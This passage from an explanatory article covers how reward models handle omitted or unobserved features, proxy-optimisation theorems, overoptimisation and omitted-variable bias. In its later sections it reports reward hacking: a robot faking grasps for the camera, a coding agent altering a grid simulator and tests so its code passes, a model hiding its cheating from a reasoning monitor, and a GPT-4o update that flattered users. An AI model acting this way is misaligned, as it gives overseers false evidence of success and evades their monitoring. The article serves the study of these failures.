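# How AI reward models should treat features that matter but were not observed

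## What does it mean for a reward model to miss something that matters?

A reward function assigns a number to every outcome, and a system built around one searches for outcomes with high numbers. An outcome could be a robot's path across a kitchen, a car journey or a chatbot's answer. Nobody can write down everything people care about in such outcomes, so the system uses a stand-in, which researchers call the proxy reward. The true reward is the scoring that would match what the people concerned want. A reward model is a proxy estimated from human feedback, usually by fitting a neural network to people's choices between pairs of outcomes.

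A proxy reward often differs from the true reward because of an omission. The proxy may leave out a property that people care about, or it may include the property when the data contain no evidence of how much it matters. The system still has to act, and any action it takes implies an assumption about that property.

### Rewards as weights times features

The simplest reward is a weighted sum of features. A feature is a property of the outcome that the reward can depend on, and its weight is how much one unit of the feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) writes this sum as r = wᵀφ, where w is the vector of weights and φ is the vector of features.

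*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) turns broad aims for driving, such as saving time, saving money and sparing the passenger discomfort, into measurable quantities: trip duration, trip cost and a passenger satisfaction score. If only duration and cost count, at −1 per minute and −0.5 per dollar, a 12-minute trip for $6 scores −15 and a 14-minute trip for $4 scores −16.

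The linear form can represent any curvature through its features. For example, if the tenth minute of delay hurts more than the first, the designer can add squared delay as a feature. But the form cannot score a property that has no feature.

### Learning the weights from comparisons

Few passengers could say that a dollar is worth half a minute to them, but most can say which of two trips they preferred. The Bradley-Terry model links such choices to rewards. It puts the probability that a person prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 at

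P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

The difference between the two trips' scores is −15 − (−16) = 1, so the model predicts that the passenger picks the quicker trip with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73. Equal scores would give 0.5. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference matters, so adding 100 to both scores leaves the prediction at 0.73. Doubling both weights raises it to 0.88, although the ranking of the trips stays the same. The overall size of the weights therefore reflects how consistently people's choices follow the reward. Shi and Knox treat every answer as free of error, and in their method only the ratios and signs of the weights matter.

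Training uses the same formula to find the weights from people's choices. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the passenger's case, the loss is 0.31 if they took the quicker trip and 1.31 if they took the cheaper one. An optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss across all the comparisons.

Reward models for chatbots use the same formula. In the usual design, as Lambert describes it, engineers take a language model and add a small linear layer that turns the network's final internal state (a long list of numbers computed from the prompt and the answer) into a single score. The score is still weights times features, but the features are learned in training and have no names. A designer therefore has no list comparable to Shi and Knox's, which they could read and notice that comfort is absent.

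### Training a system against the reward model

The modern method took shape in 2017 with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, then used the comparisons to train game-playing programs and simulated robots. For language models, Lambert describes a standard three-step recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Engineers first teach a text-completing model to answer questions. They then train a reward model on comparisons between answers. Finally, the language model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

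The rule by which a system chooses its outputs is its policy, and this last step searches for the policy that maximises

expected reward − β × (distance from the starting policy).

The distance is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities for its answers have moved from the starting model's. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting model, and a small β lets it move further to raise its score. People do not judge the answers at this stage, so anything they cared about that the reward model missed can affect the final policy only through tendencies the starting model already had.

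In current practice, this is one part of a longer process. Lambert's September 2026 edition places it beside supervised fine-tuning and beside reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Human preferences have most of their effect where no such check exists, for example on tone and style.

### Four ways to miss a feature

Someone who calls a feature "missing" may have any of four situations in mind, and each leaves different traces in the data.

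A feature is unrepresented when the reward model has no way to express it. The driving reward above includes duration and cost but not comfort. Suppose a carsick passenger picks a slower, more expensive trip because it avoids a mountain road. If the reward penalizes both time and money, no choice of the two weights makes that trip the better one, so the model can only treat the choice as human error. A robot can use this poor fit as a sign that a feature may be missing. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) describes a robot that estimates how well its features explain what a person does. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot stops adjusting its weights and tries to learn a new feature. This check can miss a problem, because the wrong features may explain a person's input fairly well, as *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations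 and Physical Corrections* (2020) notes. The robot then mistakes the effect of the missing feature for slight noise.

An unvaried feature is one that the model can express but that was absent or constant in training. Suppose a driving reward includes a comfort score, but every comparison is collected on smooth motorway, where both trips always score 7. In the Bradley-Terry formula the two comfort terms cancel (7w − 7w = 0), and the prediction stays at 0.73 whether w is −10, 0 or 10. Even a million more such comparisons would not narrow down w. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of obstacles at the edge of a robot's workspace, which demonstrators rarely need to avoid. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a robot that meets lava after its designer had planned only for grass and dirt. The method in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without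 Environment Sampling* (2026) addresses the problem with made-up comparisons. It draws feature values at random from their feasible ranges and collects preferences between the imagined results, which varies every feature on the list but does not help with features left off it.

A feature can also vary widely in the demonstrations without the teacher paying attention to it. Merker and colleagues describe a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The distance to the laptop matters to this person and varied in the demonstrations, but it was unattended. (The robotics papers say "underspecified", which also covers features that did not vary.) Merker and colleagues' model multiplies each feature's weight by an attention factor. When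 the factor is near zero, any weight fits the demonstrations equally well, so we can't tell from them whether the person does not care about the laptop or was concentrating on the cup.

Features that a person did not attend to are in one respect more dangerous than features that never varied. Comparisons in which a feature never changes provide no evidence about its weight, but when a feature changes at random across demonstrations, a learner that assumes full attention will conclude that the person is indifferent to it. Merker and colleagues observe that existing methods make this assumption and treat inconsistent behaviour as a sign of low weight.

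Their test for unattended features measures spread, since a feature's values cluster when a demonstrator controls them and scatter when nobody does. The test is sensible for the laptop, but it seems ill-suited to a feature that stayed constant throughout training, which would show no scatter and so would look well taught.

In the last situation, the feature is unseen. The model has the feature and people care about it, but the evaluator or the reward model cannot observe its value in the case being judged. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The evaluators were watching for a grasp, but the camera angle hid whether one had happened. OpenAI addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. Chatbots raise the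 same problem, but it is harder to fix with visual cues. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) notes that people rate ChatGPT's answers without seeing the web pages the system read to produce them.

### An unknown weight and an unknown value

A feature contributes its weight times its value to the reward, and either can be unknown. The coffee robot can measure its distance from the laptop to the centimetre but doesn't know how much weight to give it. With the grasping robot, everyone agreed on the weight, but whether a grasp had occurred was unknown. Lang and colleagues build their model around unknown values. In it, the person has a fixed reward function, forms a belief about what happened from what is visible, and chooses by expected reward under that belief.

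The two kinds of ignorance can look identical for a single outcome. Suppose a passenger gives each stop a weight of −2, and a trip had either no stops or three, with equal probability. The expected contribution of stops is −3. It is also −3 if the trip certainly had three stops but the weight is either 0 or −2, with equal probability.

The difference between an uncertain weight and uncertain values appears when comparing two trips. If both trips are known to have three stops, the unknown weight affects them equally and can't change the choice. If each stop is instead known to be worth −2 points, but each trip independently has an equal chance of zero or three stops, then half the time one trip is 6 points worse than the other, and the passenger can't tell which. An uncertain weight produces one error that is repeated across all outcomes in proportion to the feature, while uncertain values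 introduce a separate error for each outcome. An honest answer about how much the passenger minds stops can therefore be used for all later trips, but a count of the stops on one trip is useful only for that trip.

### What "neutral" can mean

Telling a system to stay neutral about a feature whose weight is unknown can be interpreted in at least four ways, and these interpretations can lead to different actions.

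Suppose a cleaning robot has to dry a floor. Its reward falls by 1 for each minute it takes and changes by w for each degree the room warms, but the robot has no feedback on w. Opening the window takes 20 minutes and cools the room by 3 degrees. Running a heater takes 22 minutes and warms it by 4 degrees. Using a fan takes 26 minutes and doesn't change the temperature. The designer thinks w is equally likely to be +2 or −1, so its average is +0.5.

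| Reading of "neutral" | Window | Heater | Fan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero weight for temperature | −20 | −22 | −26 | Window |
| Average weight, +0.5 a degree | −21.5 | −20 | −26 | Heater |
| Equal weights, time in minutes | −23 | −18 | −26 | Heater |
| Equal weights, time in seconds | −1,203 | −1,316 | −1,560 | Window |
| Hold the temperature where it is | ruled out | ruled out | −26 | Fan |

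With a weight of zero on temperature, the robot ignores the temperature. Giving zero weight to every feature that lacks evidence is the zero-weight default. Its merits are disputed, but it has the practical advantage of needing no further input. It also doesn't depend on the choice of units, since zero per degree Celsius is zero per degree Fahrenheit.

To compute the average weight, someone has to supply beliefs about how likely each candidate weight is. A planner that uses this average will take risks in whichever direction those beliefs lean, as the robot does here when it heats a room whose owner may well prefer it cool. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) uses the average only while the uncertainty about a weight is below a set threshold, and switches to the lowest candidate weight when the uncertainty is above it.

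Equal weights mean very little until someone chooses the units, even though they sound fair. In the table, switching from minutes to seconds changes the choice. Someone must also choose each weight's sign, for example by deciding that warmer is better.

A weight on temperature cannot express a rule to keep the temperature where it is, because a positive weight rewards warming and a negative weight rewards cooling, while the rule penalizes both. To include the rule in a linear reward, the designer would have to add the size of the temperature change as a new feature and give it a negative weight. The designer would also have to define "where it is" for a room that is already cooling by itself.

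When beliefs about a feature's weight are balanced around zero, using the average weight is the same as using zero. The robot then acts the same way whether it is confident that the weight is near zero or has no idea what it is, but it learns more from a new answer if it started out uncertain. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) builds this difference into its method. For features that look irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple on the table, the robot starts with a belief concentrated near zero. For features that the teacher neglected, the belief is also centred on zero but completely flat, so the robot favours no particular weight. Suppose, as a simplification, that a person's answer is one noisy measurement of the weight, reading 0.8. The flat belief moves to 0.8, while a belief nine times as precise as the measurement moves only to 0.08.

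### Two routes across an unfamiliar floor

A smaller example brings the problem down to a single unknown. A delivery robot has to cross a building, and its reward is −1 for each minute plus w for each tile of a kind of floor that appeared nowhere in its training. Route A takes 10 minutes and crosses five of these tiles. Route B takes 14 minutes and crosses none. The rewards are

A: −10 + 5w

B: −14

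The robot can count the tiles without error, so the values are known. But the floor is an unvaried feature, so the comparisons used in training give no information about w. It could be strongly negative if the tiles are freshly varnished, zero if they are ordinary linoleum in a new colour, or positive if the building's manager laid a rubber track for robots to use.

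## What happens when a system optimises a measure that leaves something out?

A delivery robot that gives the strange tiles no weight takes Route A and crosses five of them. With only two routes to choose from, it can't cross more than that. A planner that searches ten thousand routes will cross the tiles wherever doing so saves a second, because its score includes no penalty for crossing them. If the floor is freshly varnished, searching more routes leads to more damage.

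This happens only if avoiding the tiles slows the robot down. If the quickest route avoided the tiles anyway, a better planner would do no harm. So we need to know when the conflict between speed and protecting the tiles is strong enough to leave people worse off than before the system started.

### A world with limited resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies this question with a model in which everything people value draws on a shared pool of resources. The state of the world, s, is a list of L features, which the paper calls attributes. People want more of each feature, so a harm such as pollution is represented by its opposite, clean air. The true reward U(s) is continuous and rises with every feature. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C measures the resources the state uses and also rises with every feature. Each feature i has a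 floor bᵢ, the lowest value it can take.

The designer picks J of the L features, with J smaller than L, and gives the robot a proxy reward based only on those J. The robot then changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, until the proxy reward is as high as it can go. The path is otherwise unspecified. A proxy that gives a feature zero weight is equivalent to one that omits it, so the results apply to both unrepresented features and the zero-weight default.

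Theorem 1 applies when the robot optimises any continuous proxy reward that rises with each of its J features. If the state settles at a final point s*, every feature outside the proxy is at its lowest possible value there (s*ₖ = bₖ).

The robot cannot settle while an unmentioned feature is still above its floor. Lowering that feature slightly would free some resources, which the robot could use to increase a feature in the proxy and so raise the proxy reward.

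Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is unsurprising and may not be bad. The theorem describes only what happens to the neglected features, so the true reward can still rise if the other features improve enough.

### A recommender that improves and then gets worse

The paper's example is a system that ranks content for users. Its four features are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true reward is the sum of the features, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100, which represents the limits of users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. In the paper's plot, the true reward rises for a while as the system optimises the proxy, then levels off and drops quickly.

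The numbers below are illustrative because the paper gives no floors or starting values for this example. Every floor is 0, the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, and the starting point is (1, 1, 7, 7), a feed with little revenue but plenty of diversity and well-being. We also assume that the robot moves the two features within each pair together.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy reward | True reward |
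|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The true reward rises and then falls because the resource each feature uses is the square of its value. Raising a feature from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of resource, while lowering one from 7 to 6 frees 13. At the start, the robot gives up a little diversity for a lot of revenue, and everyone gains. Once all four features reach 5, the exchange is even, and after that the robot gives up more diversity than it gains in revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the change in true reward per unit of resource used on it. Here it is 1/(2s), where s is the feature's value, so revenue starts out seven times as sensitive as diversity.

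Most of the damage comes between the last two rows, where the proxy gains 0.14 and the true reward loses 1.86. A robot that stopped at 99% of the highest possible proxy reward would have had no net loss of true reward. But the proxy climbs steadily down the table, so someone who watched only that column would see nothing unusual at 10.

If the same system starts at (1, 1, 1, 1), it uses only 4 of the 100 units, and its true reward is 4. The robot ends at the same place as before, so the true reward rises from 4 to 14.1. If the robot uses up the spare resources before changing diversity and well-being, the true reward first rises to 16 and then falls to 14.1. People could have had 20, but they are still far better off than when they started.

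The outcome also depends on how many features the designer leaves out. When the proxy is a simple sum, the final true reward is 10 if the proxy includes one feature, 14.1 if it includes two, 17.3 if it includes three and 20 if it includes all four. A feed that starts with a true reward of 16 therefore improves when the proxy covers three of the four features.

### When is harm guaranteed?

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which an incomplete proxy can be made to do as much harm as one likes. It states that two things are equivalent:

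- For every level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
- For every level u, every continuous proxy reward that rises with each of its J < L features, and every unmentioned feature k, there is a value B such that if the floor bₖ lies below B, full optimisation of the proxy brings the true reward down to u or lower.

A compact set here is one that contains its boundary and does not extend to infinity in any direction. The compactness condition means that if you change the world far enough in any direction, you reach a state that is either impossible or bad. The condition does not involve the floors, which separately determine how far the robot can change the world.

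An invented example shows why compactness matters. Two features can sum to at most 0, the world starts at (0, 0), and the proxy contains only the first feature. If the true reward is the sum of the two features, the robot can move to (1,000, −1,000) and the true reward is still 0. The robot does no harm however far it goes in that direction, so the set of acceptable states is unbounded and therefore not compact.

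Suppose instead that each feature contributes 1 − e^(−s) to the true reward. More of a feature now helps less and less, up to a limit of 1, while a shortage hurts more and more. With a floor of −3 on the second feature, the robot finishes at (3, −3). The first feature contributes about 0.95 and the second about −19.1, for a total of about −18. A floor of −1 would have limited the loss to about 1.1. With a floor of −6 the total is about −401, although the measured feature never contributes more than 1. (The recommender can't show this effect. Squaring makes negative values use up resources as well, so its robot would stop at zero wherever the floor was.)

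Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a sufficient condition for compactness that is easier to check. Each feature's sensitivity must fall towards zero as the feature grows, the true reward and the resource cost must each be a sum of separate terms, one per feature, and each extra unit of any feature must use at least some minimum amount of resources. The first requirement, diminishing returns, matters most and is commonly met. Whether a feature has a deep floor is a separate question. A news feed can do no worse to content diversity than show one topic over and over, but a hospital scheduler that neglects an unmeasured aspect of patients' health can kill them.

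### What the theorem leaves open

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts that maximising proxies tends to go wrong but thinks compactness is the wrong explanation. He objects that the condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

Compactness is too weak a condition to guarantee harm, because the lower limit on a feature may not be low enough for harm to occur. In Neth's example, people care about the sum of two features x and y, possible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither feature can fall below 0, and the proxy is x. Optimising the proxy ends with a true reward of about 4.25. That is a loss if the world began at (3, 3), where the reward was 6, but a small gain if it began at (2, 2), where the reward was 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why one is a loss and the other a gain.

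The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes any true reward with a lower limit. Suppose we pass x + y through an S-shaped function so that the result always lies between 0 and 1. The ranking of states stays the same, and optimising the proxy leads to the same outcome as before, but the condition no longer holds. Neth argues that optimising a proxy can go badly even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

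He proposes two conditions to replace it. Minimal Balance requires at least one unmentioned feature to be above its floor in the best possible states. If this holds, maximising the proxy can't reach the best outcome. Actual Balance requires some unmentioned feature to be above its floor currently, and every possible state with that feature at its floor to be worse than the current one. If this holds, then by Theorem 1 a robot whose optimisation converges will leave people worse off than if it had done nothing.

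Actual Balance is a slightly stronger condition than the argument needs. The recommender doesn't satisfy it from (1, 1, 7, 7), because a feed with no well-being could still score 17.3, above the starting score of 16, by dividing its resources among the other three features. Yet optimising the proxy still lowers the feed's score from 16 to 14.1. It would be enough to compare the starting point with states in which all the unmentioned features are at their minimum values together, because Theorem 1 shows that the robot ends up in such a state.

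Neth's approach shifts the question from the shape of the reward to the present state of the world. A system introduced into a well-run school or a healthy community can use up many good things that nobody has measured, while in a situation that is already neglected, like the feed at (1, 1, 1, 1), there may be little to lose. Both sets of results describe the long run, not how fast the robot approaches its final state.

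### Can a proxy cover everything and still fail?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems concern proxies that omit features. Neth points out that other proxies include every feature but combine them crudely, for example by weighting them equally because nobody knows the right weights. Others measure something different that usually correlates with what people want. The theorems do not directly cover either of these kinds.

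Including a feature in the proxy protects it only if its weight is roughly right, and badly wrong weights can do more harm than leaving features out. When the earlier recommender optimises a proxy that includes all four features but puts ten times too much weight on revenue, it ends with revenue at 9.85 and each of the others just under 1, for a true reward of 12.8. It reached 14.1 with the proxy that ignored diversity and well-being.

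Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, took up Neth's point. They study proxies that rise with every feature people care about and differ from the true reward only in how they trade one feature for another. Such a proxy counts as η-catastrophic if optimising it pushes the expected true reward down to η or below in the limit, whatever the optimiser and wherever it starts. When the range of possible feature values is bounded, they prove that an η-catastrophic proxy exists exactly when some state on the efficient frontier has a true reward of η or less. (On the efficient frontier, nobody can raise one feature without lowering another.)

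The paper illustrates this with an agent that runs a restaurant's kitchen and whose objective depends on two features, the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Cheap ingredients stretch the budget to more meals. The frontier includes a state in which the kitchen serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its lowest, and some proxy that rises with both features reaches its maximum in that state.

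Whether a bad trade-off is likely to do serious damage depends on the shape of the set of possible states. In the paper's example, people want 2a + b and the agent maximises a + 2b. If a and b can't be negative and must sum to at most 10, people get 10 when they could have had 20, a loss of half. If instead their squares must sum to at most 100, people get 17.9 when they could have had 22.4, a loss of a fifth. Cross and colleagues also find that a proxy of this kind can reach the worst possible state only if the set of states has a shape they regard as not very natural.

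Another of their results seems more alarming. Suppose training guarantees that the proxy is within a small tolerance of the true reward almost everywhere in a bounded, continuous world. Some proxy will pass this test and still have its maximum at the worst state, however small the tolerance and however rare the exceptions. One example is the true reward plus a spike at the worst state, thin enough that the test hardly ever samples it.

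Cross and colleagues note that these results show that bad proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one. Estimating that would take a probability distribution over the proxies that training can yield, which nobody has supplied. They describe the spiked proxy as not particularly natural and expect that under a strict test most natural proxies would serve people well. Even so, a test on randomly sampled outcomes is weak protection, because an optimiser searches for the highest point and will go to a spike if there is one.

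### How much would a designer have to specify?

One might hope to exclude bad proxies by giving the system more information about what people want. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) estimate how much information this would take. They consider consequentialist rewards, meaning rewards that depend only on outcomes, and an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy.

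One definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first is the value people get from a policy that carries no information about the environment or their wishes, such as a humanoid robot with random controls that falls over and lies there. The second is the value they get when a highly capable agent pursues a reward unrelated to theirs. The robot is useless but harmless, whereas the capable agent may rearrange the world for a purpose nobody shares. A result counts as catastrophic if its value to people falls below a threshold set somewhere between the two baselines.

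Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the information a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V, q).

Here V is the safety threshold, and q is roughly the value that optimising an unrelated reward would bring. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that does so with probability q. p is the largest chance, for any single outcome, that a capable agent could bring that outcome about, averaged over environments. A small p increases the requirement because, if each outcome is rarely achievable, the designer needs to have identified many safe ones in advance.

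Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a sufficient plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. The formula can give much smaller numbers. If V = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p is one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 million bits, less than a third of a megabyte. By their own analysis, the relevant quantity is the number of bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which is about seven if one outcome in a hundred is safe. Their conclusion therefore depends on the unmeasured assumption that safe outcomes are astronomically rare.

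The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But when a reward is made of weights and features, learning how much a passenger values a minute tells us something about every trip. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a version in which knowledge carries over perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. That version is slightly closer to how reward models generalise. The theorem fits best when no amount of feedback on familiar outcomes would reveal the missing feature.

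A more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that maximises the proxy but is penalised for moving away from a harmless starting policy, much as the β term penalises such movement in language-model training. Under a mild condition, for any budget of information, however small, some combination of proxy and optimisation strength does better than the starting policy. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a suitable strength exists for the proxy a developer happens to have.

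### Paying less for what can be measured

Economists had met a similar problem in designing pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, set out to explain, among other things, why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and their workers respond strongly to bonuses. Their answer is that most jobs involve several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers will spend more time on what the test covers and less on everything else.

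Suppose a worker has one measured and one unmeasured task, and doesn't mind risk. The best bonus per unit of effort on the measured task is then

bonus = B₁ − k × B₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, and k is the effort the unmeasured task loses when the measured one gains a unit. Let both values be 1. If the tasks don't interfere, k is 0 and the employer should pay the full value, 1. If every extra hour on test preparation takes 0.8 hours from other teaching, the bonus should fall to 0.2. If it takes a whole hour, the best bonus is zero and the school should pay a flat salary. A worker who dislikes risk should get a smaller bonus still, since test scores also depend on luck.

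The employer can apply this result without measuring the neglected task. They only need a rough idea of how much the task matters and how much the bonus would draw effort away from it. The result is therefore useful when a designer suspects that a feature is important but can't score it.

It assumes that the worker will put some effort into the unmeasured task without extra pay. A route planner with a hand-written reward has no such default behaviour. A language model arguably does, since its earlier training taught it to write readable and mostly relevant text. A large β helps preserve that behaviour, so it works rather like a small bonus.

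### Omitted features and loopholes

Researchers have collected many examples of specification gaming, or reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. The examples mix two kinds of failure that need different fixes.

A proxy can correctly measure what it names but leave out something else that matters. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Amodei and Clark, 2016) describes a program that played a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course but none for finishing the race. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets whenever they reappeared, and it outscored human players without finishing.

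A loophole, by contrast, lets the system raise the number without producing what the number is supposed to measure. A programming agent that edits its tests so that they pass doesn't improve its code by doing so. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems don't describe this, because their robot can raise a measured feature only by providing more of it, which uses limited resources, while editing a test uses almost none.

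An example from Marklund and colleagues contains both failures. They imagine a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid. Its proxy counts power outages and checks whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. This reduces outages but also reduces the margin of safety, which the proxy doesn't measure. The agent then alters the simulator so that its code keeps passing, which means that a pass is no longer evidence of safety.

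A designer repairs an omission by adding a feature and finding its weight, whereas fixing a loophole requires a measurement that the system can't tamper with. This difference remains even though one could describe any loophole as an omission by adding "the simulator is intact" to the list of features.

### Overoptimisation in earlier experiments

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on flawed proxy rewards in four simulated settings, including traffic control and pandemic management. They varied how capable the agents were, for example by using larger networks or training for longer. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward.

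In one traffic simulation, people wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged onto the motorway normally. An agent with a larger network learned to hold cars back on the slip road, which kept traffic on the motorway moving fast while the waiting cars stood still. In several settings, the true reward dropped sharply once agents passed some level of capability, so developers who had tested only weaker agents would have had little warning.

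Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the same effect in language models. Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every step of training, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its comparisons of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the scores that the proxy and the large reward model gave its answers.

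One method they used was best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. A larger n means stronger optimisation. Gao and colleagues measured how far the results had moved from the original model by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and found that the large model's score closely followed

R(d) = d × (α − β × d).

The curve fitted for reinforcement learning was slightly different, R(d) = d × (α − β × log d). In both formulas α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the penalty in the training objective. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best-of-n score rises from 0 to a peak of 1 at d = 2, then returns to 0 at d = 4. Larger proxy models gave better curves.

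As Neth notes, these curves resemble the ones in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but that doesn't show that missing features caused the decline. The proxies were smaller than the model they imitated and were trained on only a sample of its judgements, but no feature had been removed from them. The small errors that result from these limits are enough to cause a decline, because a strong optimiser selects the answers that the proxy overrates most.

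The fitted curve shows where to stop only if developers can measure the true reward. Gao and colleagues could, because their "human" was a model they could query at will. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that in general developers can't locate the turning point in advance, and should therefore accept a limit on how hard they optimise general-purpose systems. The recommender supports the first claim, since its proxy rises at the same rate before and after the turning point. The paper also claims that under strong optimisation the true reward may plausibly fall without limit by default. That is much harder to defend, because with floors at zero, the recommender's true reward can't fall below 14.1 from any starting point, however hard it optimises.

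### Cheating coding agents in 2025 and 2026

Newer evidence comes mostly from agents that write software. These agents are often scored by tests, and they can often access the files that contain those tests. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) describe a model in training that made test programs exit early with a success code, so the tests never ran. When they penalised the model for reasoning that revealed such plans, it learned to keep cheating but mention it less.

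Marklund and colleagues cite ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2026), a benchmark that measures how often coding agents cheat on tests. It changes the tests in ordinary programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so the pass rate directly measures cheating. Researchers therefore don't have to read through an agent's work to decide whether it cheated, as they did in most earlier studies.

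Omitted features are harder to count than loopholes, because the score contains no trace of them and an investigator has to know what to look for. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter and agree with users too much. According to OpenAI's account, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The results of standard evaluations and trials with a small group of users had looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery.

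## What do unmeasured features do to the preferences a model learns?

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the designer leaves some features out of the proxy, but the others keep sensible weights. In a reward model trained on human feedback, those remaining weights can go wrong too. If people's choices depend on something the model can't represent, training adjusts the weights on the features it does have to fit those choices as closely as possible.

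### Where the missing weight goes

Suppose people judge a chatbot's answers by length and accuracy. Each extra hundred words costs an answer 0.5 points, because reading takes time, and each point on a ten-point accuracy scale adds 2:

true reward = −0.5 × length + 2 × accuracy.

The reward model can measure length but not accuracy. In the training data, longer answers tend to be more accurate because their writers had more to say. When one answer to a question is a hundred words longer than another, it is on average 0.6 points more accurate. So we can split any difference in accuracy into a part that length predicts and a remainder unrelated to length:

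accuracy difference = 0.6 × length difference + remainder.

Putting this into the true reward gives

reward difference = (−0.5 + 2 × 0.6) × length difference + 2 × remainder.

The model can't see the remainder, so it learns a weight of −0.5 + 1.2 = +0.7 for length. The general rule is

learned weight = true weight + omitted weight × slope,

where the slope is the average change in the omitted feature for one more unit of the included feature. Statisticians call the last term omitted-variable bias.

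The weight of +0.7 has the wrong sign, but it predicts people's choices better than −0.5 would. Someone who could see only the lengths of two answers should predict that people will prefer the longer one. The wrong sign becomes a problem when developers train a policy against this reward, because the easiest way for a language model to raise its score is to add words, and padding is easier to write than facts. Five hundred words of padding raise the proxy reward by 3.5 and lower the true reward by 2.5. Among padded answers, extra length no longer goes with extra accuracy, but the learned weight still rewards length as if it did. New comparisons would expose the error, but developers who follow the standard recipe collect none at this stage.

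A designer who wrote the reward by hand and forgot to include accuracy would probably still have penalised length, and the policy would have written curt answers. The learned reward instead favours length, so the policy writes overly long answers.

The formula also shows that a feature the model could not represent or see distorts the other weights only if it varied and people responded to it. An unvaried feature can't explain any choice, and an unattended feature had no influence on what people chose, so omitting either one does not distort the other weights.

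### Smaller weights without any correlation

The formula implies that if the slope is zero, omitting a feature from a linear regression, which predicts a number, does no harm to the other weights. Omitting one from a reward model can still harm them, because reward models predict choices with an S-shaped logistic curve.

*Effects of Omitting Non-confounding Predictors From General Relative-Risk Models for Binary Outcomes* (Cologne, Furukawa and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated medical study in which radiation and body mass index each independently raised the risk of disease. The true logistic weight on radiation was 0.405. When body mass index had its strongest effect, a model with both features estimated this weight at 0.403, and a model without body mass index estimated it at 0.315.

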